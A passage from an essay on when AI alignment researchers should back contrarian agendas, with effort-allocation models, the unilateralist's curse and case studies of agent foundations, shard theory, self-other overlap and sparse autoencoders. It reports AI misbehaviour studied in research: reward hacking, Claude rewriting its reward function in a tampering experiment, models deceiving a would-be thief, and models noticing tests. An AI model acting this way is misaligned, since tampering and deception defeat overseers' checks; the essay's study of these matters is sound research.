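- popular: 0.03 × 0.30 × e^(−3) ≈ 0.00045
- contrarian: 0.03 × 0.03 × e^(−0.06) ≈ 0.00085

A newcomer does almost twice as much good on the contrarian agenda, even though it is ten times less likely to work. The popular agenda already has 95% of the success that any amount of effort could give it, while work on the contrarian one has hardly begun. The two are equally good choices when the contrarian *P* is about 1.6%.

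The benefit to the field is small, though. By Kitcher's formula, the best split of these 102 researchers is 89 on the popular agenda and 13 on the contrarian one. Moving the 11 people needed to reach that split would raise the chance that at least one agenda succeeds from about 28.7% to 28.9%. If success means human survival, the extra 0.2 percentage points may still be well worth having.

These figures also assume that at most one agenda can work. If the agendas' chances of success are independent, the contrarian agenda matters only in the 71.5% of cases where the popular one fails. The extra researcher's contribution then falls to about 0.00061, and the contrarian *P* has to be at least 2.2%.

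The answer depends heavily on the doubter's estimate of *P*. If the true *P* is 0.3%, a tenth of what the doubter thought, another researcher adds only about 0.00008 and would do more than five times as much good on the popular agenda. A doubter who thinks 3% and 0.3% are equally likely should use the average, 1.65%, which is barely high enough to favor the other agenda over the popular one.

Researchers who pursue a contrarian idea probably often overestimate its chances. If 20 researchers make honest but rough guesses about how likely an idea is to work, the one with the highest guess will usually be the one who starts working on it. Someone about to start a contrarian agenda should therefore lower their estimate before using it, and lower it further if they can't say where it came from.

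How quickly an agenda responds to effort also matters. The table shows what happens if the 0.03 in the formula falls to 0.01, either for the contrarian agenda alone or for both. The last row shows the case where the uneasy researcher is right to doubt the popular agenda and its *P* is really 0.10.

| Assumptions | One more researcher adds to the popular agenda | One more adds to the contrarian agenda | Contrarian *P* needed |
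|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.00045 | 0.00085 | 1.6% |
| Contrarian *P* is really 0.3% | 0.00045 | 0.00008 | 1.6% |
| Contrarian agenda responds a third as fast | 0.00045 | 0.00029 | 4.6% |
| Both respond a third as fast | 0.00110 | 0.00029 | 11% |
| Popular *P* is really 0.10 | 0.00015 | 0.00085 | 0.5% |

If both agendas respond slowly to added effort, the popular one is far from exhausted, and newcomers can still be useful there. A deadline can cause a slow response. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years should be less willing to start an unlikely agenda than someone who expects it in 30, unless the agenda can produce results quickly.

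A doubt about the popular agenda reduces how promising any alternative must be to deserve effort, even if the doubter has no particular alternative in mind. But the doubt is hardly any evidence that a given alternative will work. A researcher who is convinced that the main method will fail can easily make the mistake of thinking that their own idea will succeed.

Kitcher also considers methods whose chance of success rises slowly until enough people work on them. Suppose that the contrarian agenda needs 40 researchers to reach its full potential, and that its chance of success is *P*(3(*n*/40)² − 2(*n*/40)³). A third researcher then adds only 0.00026 to that chance, less than they would add to the popular agenda's. But ten newcomers who arrive together add 0.0063, compared with 0.0039 if they all join the popular agenda. Kitcher notes that the head of a laboratory can solve this problem by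 moving a whole group at once. A funder could do the same by funding either a small team or no one, rather than one isolated person.

In the original example, a scientist who only wanted credit would not choose the contrarian agenda. If everyone on a successful agenda is equally likely to get the credit, a newcomer has about a 0.28% chance of it on the popular agenda and 0.09% on the contrarian one. The field benefits from what the newcomer adds to an agenda's chance of success, but the newcomer's chance of credit is that agenda's total chance of success divided by the number of people on it. Kitcher's encouraging result about selfish scientists holds only if methods respond quickly to added effort and the less likely method is not too unlikely to succeed. Otherwise, someone would need a reason other than credit to choose the contrarian agenda, such as a strong hunch or a funder's offer.

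### Working on an idea without believing it

None of this gives the researcher a reason to believe in the contrarian agenda. Its chance of success is still 3%, and the researcher should give that figure to funders and students. Keeping to that estimate is hard in practice, because few people can work for years on something they expect to fail. A researcher who comes to believe in the agenda may be more motivated but will also find it harder to stop, which can do harm, as it does with the stubborn, isolated doctors in Zollman's model. It would help to write down at the start what result would be a reason to quit.

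A reader who remains unconvinced can also choose work that doesn't follow from their own belief. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% can reasonably work on preventing one, just as people work on making aircraft safer without expecting the next flight to crash. The reader could also try to turn the doubt into a proper argument. If few people develop objections to the case for catastrophe full time, as Sempere suspected, one more person may contribute more by doing so than by joining the many who defend the case.

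The argument for neglected work applies to very few ideas. In the original example, an agenda that nobody works on needs a *P* of about 1.5% to justify a first researcher. If only one agenda can succeed and the popular one has a 30% chance, the others have at most a 70% chance between them, so no more than 46 can reach 1.5%. People can think of thousands of ideas for aligning AI, so nearly all of them must be below 1.5%. An idea's neglect is therefore a weak reason to start working on it, especially if several capable people have looked at it and moved on.

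### When one person's hunch can harm everyone

The models so far assume that a failed agenda wastes only the effort put into it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actions that any one member of a group can take and that affect everybody. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, for example, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

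Suppose that an action would do harm, with a true value of −1. Several well-meaning people each estimate its value, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and each will act if their own estimate is above zero. Any one of them has about a 16% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one of *N* people acts is

1 − 0.84^*N*

That is about 50% for four people and 97% for 20. This can happen even if nobody in the group is selfish or biased, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

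Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who can each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group acts about as often as it should. They can discuss the decision and follow the group's judgment, or each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than zero.

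The same problem arises when one person can block something that everyone else rightly supports, and either doubter could be that person. An unmoved reader at an AI company might think the fears are silly and switch off a safeguard. An uneasy researcher might be sure the safeguard is useless and publish a way around it to prove it. In both cases the doubter's strong feeling is a warning sign, because the person who acts is likely to be the one with the estimate furthest from everyone else's.

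*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. This is a fair objection to using the principle everywhere, although people are more likely to remember the mavericks who were right than those who were wrong. The objection has less force against a narrow version that covers only serious, irreversible harm.

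Most alignment research does not need even the narrow version of the principle, because colleagues can ignore a theory that fails. The principle matters when a project could make AI systems more capable, reveal a way to attack them, or let a dangerous system out of its test environment. The researcher can still follow the hunch there, as long as other people have a say before anything is published or released.

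## The record of contrarian alignment agendas

Several alignment researchers have spent years on a hunch that most of their colleagues did not share, and some have written candidly about how it went. The four cases here differ in how soon anyone could tell whether the hunch was any good. In three of them researchers backed an unpopular approach, and in the fourth they doubted a popular one.

### MIRI and agent foundations

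The Singularity Institute, which Muehlhauser led in 2012, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following year and made agent foundations its main research area. Its researchers suspected that people could not reliably align a machine much smarter than themselves without a better theory of what an agent is. They asked, for example, how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 but said it had strong reservations about this research.

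In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI describes its members as people who "share a loose set of intuitions about the challenges" of smarter-than-human AI. The institute had already dropped one strong intuition, that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Its founders had set it up in 2000 on that assumption, to build such AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, then decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

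Agent foundations research produced theorems and concepts but few predictions that an experiment could contradict, because a theory of ideal reasoning implies little about what a particular trained network will do. The researchers could judge whether the work was interesting, but they had not agreed on what result would be a reason to stop.

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new programme with more engineering. Nate Soares reported in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. Outsiders couldn't check this assessment because it rested on the two men's own level of hope. It also didn't cover MIRI's agent foundations work, which continued with a team of the same size.

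MIRI later put policy and public communication first, mainly because it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. It had also found politicians and the public more willing to listen than expected. Staff member Lisa Thiergart dissented in the update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators set safety standards.

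According to MIRI's newsletter, the agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. In August, one of its members, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not secured a grant.

In a comment on the institute's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Such influence is only weak evidence that a theory would help anyone build a safe machine, but the team's departure is also weak evidence against the theory. Eleven years is a short time to develop a new branch of theory, and someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has reason to stop such work even if it is sound.

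### Whether a breakthrough should sound like one

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, suggested a way to judge a proposal before it has results. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Ngo, 2022), he argues that someone who has made a breakthrough on a hard scientific problem should be able to explain the main insight compellingly. Even listeners who don't believe the idea solves the problem should easily see that it would be a big insight if it were true, as with Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration.

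Ngo admits exceptions. Turing's first description of his machines could reasonably have looked like a complicated mess, and physicists at first saw the quantum as a trick to make their equations work.

Ngo then lists the insights behind several alignment proposals and finds none of them big enough to solve the hard version of the problem. He found the proposal to break complex tasks into parts that people can supervise less compelling over time, because everybody already breaks tasks down when they evaluate them, and the hard part is specifying how. He also rejects Stuart Russell's claim that a machine will accept correction if it is uncertain what people want, but praises Russell for stating it clearly enough to make the disagreement obvious.

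These verdicts rest on Ngo's belief that whatever pushes a system towards general intelligence also pushes it towards misalignment. If so, a researcher who tries out ideas without a strong guiding insight is more likely to reach a proposal whose flaw they can't see than one that works. Ngo found this belief hard to pass on, and knew of no way to persuade people of it except to take them through each proposal in turn.

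To save that effort, Ngo asks researchers to say which part of a proposal addresses the hard part of alignment, or to admit that the proposal is meant only for a world where alignment is fairly easy. He once wondered how a proposal by Paul Christiano would translate an AI's concepts into human ones. When Ngo asked, Christiano mainly answered that this step might turn out to be easy.

The researcher Adam Shimi replied that the test was too strict. He argued that great insights look clean once the theory is finished, but that scientists usually reach them through clumsy and partly wrong ideas that they later throw away. Anyone who kept only compelling ideas would abandon these productive mistakes early. Ngo largely accepted this. He said he would be happy if the post merely led people to separate "I have an insight that might be big enough" from "I have made little progress, but this is my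 best direction".

Eric Drexler objected that alignment is an engineering problem like spaceflight, which people solved by improving and combining many components. Asking which component solved the hard problem would have been a mistake. The dispute is still open. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment could well be about as hard as the Apollo programme and is probably not as hard as the P versus NP problem in mathematics, though it might be. Drexler's advice suits a problem like Apollo, while Ngo's suits one like P versus NP.

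With Shimi's correction, Ngo's test is a reasonable check on people who claim to have a solution, but a poor way to choose what to explore. The uneasy researcher can pass the corrected test by admitting that they have a direction, not an answer.

### Alex Turner's doubt about reward

Quintin Pope also replied to Ngo, summarising the idea behind his own research in a few sentences. He suggested that brain-like learning systems first learn many shallow stand-ins for their reward, and that these then steer further learning in ways that preserve them. If that is right, good behaviour learned by a weak system might survive as the system becomes powerful, but so might a refusal to let anyone switch it off.

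That spring Pope took a related idea to Alex Turner, who was finishing a doctorate on alignment and writes online as TurnTrout. Pope asked why neuroscientists, who know how the brain's reward system works, don't try to stimulate their own. After a few days Turner noticed that he already expected, intuitively, that Pope was broadly right. He had not let himself think so, because it seemed insufficiently sceptical to believe that anyone could solve alignment. He then raised his estimate at once so that it would stop rising predictably, as Carlsmith recommends.

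Turner still gave the idea only a 5% chance of being a direct and fairly short route to solving alignment. He decided to publicise it anyway, though he thought there was about a 95% chance he would look a little silly.

Turner also concluded that he had deferred too much. When a respected person's comment confused him, he used to assume that he had misread it. Once Pope's idea gave him hope, he felt much worse about the field's better-known approaches, although it gave him no specific objection to them. He suspected that he had never had much hope in them and hadn't wanted to admit it. His position was very close to the uneasy researcher's. But he wrote his account soon after being won over, when people tend to judge their old views harshly.

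The doubt itself became an essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a system so that actions that led to a high numerical reward become more likely. Textbooks often describe such a system as trying to maximise its reward, and some prominent writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, expected a powerful one to seize control of the reward signal. Turner argued that this does not follow, using the example of a robot that tidies up:

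1. A person presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in the bin.
2. The algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin.
3. Thoughts about the button played no part in the action, so the algorithm doesn't strengthen them.
4. When the robot later becomes able to understand the button, it has learned to care about rubbish. Pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons, so it has a reason not to.

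One obvious objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in every training task, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. Evolution likewise selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

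Turner limited the argument to certain training algorithms and said he had not analysed language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. The argument turned out to be weak there, because a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts. The third step may therefore fail, and Turner has withdrawn that part of the argument.

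By 2025 many people thought events had refuted the essay, because models often "hacked" their rewards, such as by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner nearly agreed and drafted a post conceding the point, but a "nagging unease" led him to remember that the essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal itself, which is different from finding an unintended way to complete a task. He made this case in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

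The best test so far is an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged the language model Claude to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it happened in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in none of 100,000 trials of a model that had not gone through the training. Tampering was very rare, as Turner expected, but the training did seem to cause some.

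Commenters were only partly persuaded. One thought the evidence counted against pure reward seekers, but suggested that training could make smart models want to "solve the task" by any means, including tampering with test code. Such models, the commenter thought, would be dangerous for similar reasons. Another mentioned a model that had to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer, and doubted that Turner's distinction was natural. The essay's claim has held up partly because it was narrower than many readers had thought.

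Turner now considers direct reward seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. He has published the conditions that would prove him wrong. After standard training, and with no instruction to maximise reward, a system would have to choose reward over finishing its task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

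### A mouse, a maze and a booked prediction

Turner and Pope developed the doubt into shard theory, which holds that a trained system has many separate goals, or shards, that become active in different situations. At the end of 2022 Turner switched from theory to experiments, partly because he was tired of arguing online. His team studied a small neural network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

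In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023) invited others to predict their team's results and promised to publish the findings whether or not they were impressive. The team members had each written down their own predictions before looking at the results.

Turner had proposed one behavioural test in advance. If the mouse cared only about reward, the length of the path to the cheese should matter, but the straight-line distance should not. Shard theory suggested that the mouse would be more attracted to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even if the path was just as long. The team found this effect in a sample of 8,000 mazes.

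Turner's team also wrongly expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese if it had to decide far from the top-right corner, where it had found cheese in training. With the other distances held constant, it was more likely to, and the team said this confused them. A formula based on four distances still predicted the mouse's choice correctly in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese.

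In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network had several goals that depended on context. This supports shard theory only modestly, because the team had picked a network whose training left its goal ambiguous, and other theories would also allow for mixed goals in such a network.

The most useful result was a technique for changing the network's behavior. The team recorded the network's internal activity with and without cheese in the maze, and took the difference. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" while the network ran, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. After seeing this work in a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% chance that the method would be a big deal for language models. He and others soon used such steering vectors to change the tone and topic of what language models write, and dozens of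 papers followed. But at Google DeepMind, Turner and a colleague failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with the method.

In 2024 Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct, but he wished he had stated its claims as separate propositions that people could criticise. In 2026 the research training programme MATS was still recruiting for his group. MATS's *Team Shard* lists a mathematical version of the theory among the remaining work.

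### AE Studio and self-other overlap

The software consultancy AE Studio began its alignment work with a doubt about the whole field. Berg (2023), in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*, set out the company's plan to look for promising ideas that other researchers had overlooked. AE Studio had first intended to spend its consulting profits on brain-computer interfaces, hoping to make people better at solving problems such as alignment, but it turned to alignment itself when powerful AI began to seem nearer.

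In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company later cited its own poll to argue that researchers' pessimism about the field is a reason to pursue neglected approaches. The poll is evidence for doubting the popular agendas, but not for pursuing any particular neglected one.

One idea it tried came from brain research on empathy. When people watch someone else in pain, their brain activity partly resembles the activity caused by their own pain. The resemblance is weaker in people with psychopathic traits, who are also more likely to deceive. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model would deceive less if it represented itself and others more similarly.

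The researchers gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model or about someone else. They measured how much the model's internal activity differed between the two prompts, then adjusted the model to shrink the difference. They tested for deception with a scenario in which the model could mislead a would-be thief about where to find something valuable.

Carauleanu and colleagues trained five versions of each of three language models and tested every version on 250 examples. In Mistral 7B, deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, and the researchers detected no loss of general ability. All the training took about 65 minutes.

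The fall is too large to be chance, since random error on a rate of 15.9% is only about two percentage points with 250 examples. Its meaning is less clear, because the training prompts closely resembled the test. The model may have learned in general to treat other people's goals as its own, or it may have learned only to answer questions about thieves differently. Comparing it with a model trained directly to answer such questions honestly would help show whether the overlap itself matters.

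Critics doubted that the method would work on a much more capable system, which would often need to tell its own situation from other people's. The company replied that it had never claimed a full solution and that nobody else had one. That is fair, but anyone could defend an untested idea the same way. *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning* (Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues, 2025), a later blog post, summarises the paper's main results. The main evidence still comes from the people who proposed the method.

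### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and each number usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them. It rewrites the list *x* as a much longer list of features *f*, most of which are zero at any one time, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from those features. Training minimises

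‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature and give the feature a name, such as "God" or "legal language".

Sparse autoencoders were the most popular method for interpreting the internals of language models in 2023 and 2024. Some researchers suspected that the features the method found looked more meaningful than they were. In May 2024 one of them, Stephen Casper, published ten predictions, with probabilities, about what Anthropic's next paper on the method would show. He thought the paper would almost certainly include features that looked right on inspection, but was unlikely to show that they did a practical job better than existing tools. When the paper appeared later that month, Casper wrote that it fell short of even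 those expectations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had backed the method heavily. In 2024 it released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and training them took about 15% as much computing power as training the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In March 2025 the team reported a practical test of whether the autoencoders' features could help detect users with harmful intentions, including in kinds of prompts missing from the training examples.

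The competing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the original activations. The probe was almost perfect, while detectors built from the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder than on the originals, so the autoencoder was losing useful information. The team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

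Despite this result, the team thought that sparse autoencoders might still help people explore a model when they don't know what to look for, since a probe needs labelled examples of what it is looking for. But other evidence also counted against the tool. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text.

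By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up the goal of fully understanding how a model works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) argued for judging methods by measurable tasks connected to safety. As an example, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether its Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods. Steering, a by-product of Turner's work, was still in use after the field had largely moved on from the tool it had favoured.

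Linear probes existed long before sparse autoencoders became popular, so anyone with the doubt could have proposed this comparison at the start. Testing the two methods on a single practical task might have saved the field a year or more of work based on an assumed result.

### Who pays for unpopular work

There is little evidence on how funders treated unpopular proposals in 2025 and 2026, and most of it comes from people who got funding from someone. Rejected applicants seldom publish their proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rejected ideas were good.

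AE Studio largely avoided the problem by paying for its own research, which a doubter without a profitable company can't do. It calls its laboratory "self-funded and independent", though a grants programme run by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, helped pay for the self-other overlap work. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 people work on the agenda full time.

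At the end of 2024, MIRI had enough money for about two years and was unsure what would follow (MIRI 2024). During its 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for concrete reasons why a rational funder should choose MIRI over similar organisations. By then MIRI was raising money mainly for policy work, so its fundraising is weak evidence of the demand for agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, invited proposals in early 2025 for about $40 million of technical research in 21 areas, including "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. The invitation shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to consider unusual ideas, but not how many it funded.

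The few known cases suggest that an unpopular idea attracts support more easily once it has produced something others can use. Turner's group kept its place at MATS because of steering vectors and later methods, though the theory behind them is still unfinished. Favoring ideas with usable results is sensible when results can come quickly, but it works against theoretical work like agent foundations, which may need years to produce anything. A funder who wants some of that work has to choose it deliberately.

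### How the four compare

| Agenda or doubt | First clear test | Cost of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | None after 11 years | – | Influential concepts, no verdict |
| Shard theory | Within about a year | A few people for a few months, using an existing network | One effect as predicted, one the opposite |
| Self-other overlap | Within months | About an hour of training, plus preparation | Deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9% |
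| Doubts about sparse autoencoders | About 18 months after the method became popular | One team's comparison with a simple probe | The popular method did worse |

How quickly a doubt could be tested depended more on its subject than on how strongly anyone held it. Three of the doubts concerned existing systems, so a small team could check them, while the institute's concerned machines that nobody has built. However, a quick test covers only part of the original doubt. Fewer lies about a burglary don't show that a superintelligent machine would be honest, and a mouse's preference for cheese reveals little about what such a machine would want.

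Like the historical cases, these four agendas are ones people remember, so they can't show how often contrarian agendas succeed. Neither these four nor any popular agenda has solved alignment, so it is too early to tell whether the contrarians or the majority chose better. The record is more informative about method, because the same differences in practice determined how much each group learned.

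### Steps for testing a doubt

1. State the doubt as a prediction. Say what someone would observe, how often, and what would count against you. Turner published his exact conditions only after people had spent three years disagreeing about what his essay had claimed.
2. Find the cheapest test that could prove you wrong. Use a model that already exists, and compare the method you doubt with the simplest alternative. If you have an idea of your own, give it the same treatment.
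3. Set a date and a result for stopping before you begin. Otherwise the decision will depend on how hopeful you feel, as it did for the leaders of MIRI's 2017 programme.
4. Report your independent impression separately from your all-things-considered view.

Suppose the uneasy researcher's team trains a model to be honest by having people rate its answers. After an interview like the nurses', the researcher decides that the unease is about questions whose answers the raters can't judge. To test this, the researcher might use 200 questions that specialists can answer but ordinary raters can't. The researcher predicts that training with ordinary raters will at least double the number of convincing wrong answers. The work should take two weeks.

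The researcher's own impression is that the method has this flaw with 70% probability. After counting the colleagues' confidence, it is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the flaw is real, the predicted result has a 60% chance of appearing, and if not, 10%. The result would therefore multiply the odds by 6:

2/3 × 6 = 4, or 80%

If the result doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, and the probability falls to about 23%. These figures are invented, but writing down real estimates would show whether two weeks of work could change anyone's mind. The researcher might agree in advance to return to the team's main project if this test and one other both fail by the end of March.

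A reader unpersuaded by the case for catastrophe can do the same with one of its steps. For example, if they doubt that trained machines would ever seek reward for its own sake, they could adopt Turner's conditions and decide now how much to raise their estimate if a laboratory meets them. Such a result would leave the other steps open, so it should not settle the whole question.

When the uneasy researcher applies for money, the funder needs both figures. The 70% is the figure to combine with other people's impressions, and the 40% is the probability the researcher would use to bet. A low second figure doesn't rule out the work, since Turner had only 5% confidence in Pope's idea when he decided to risk his reputation on it.
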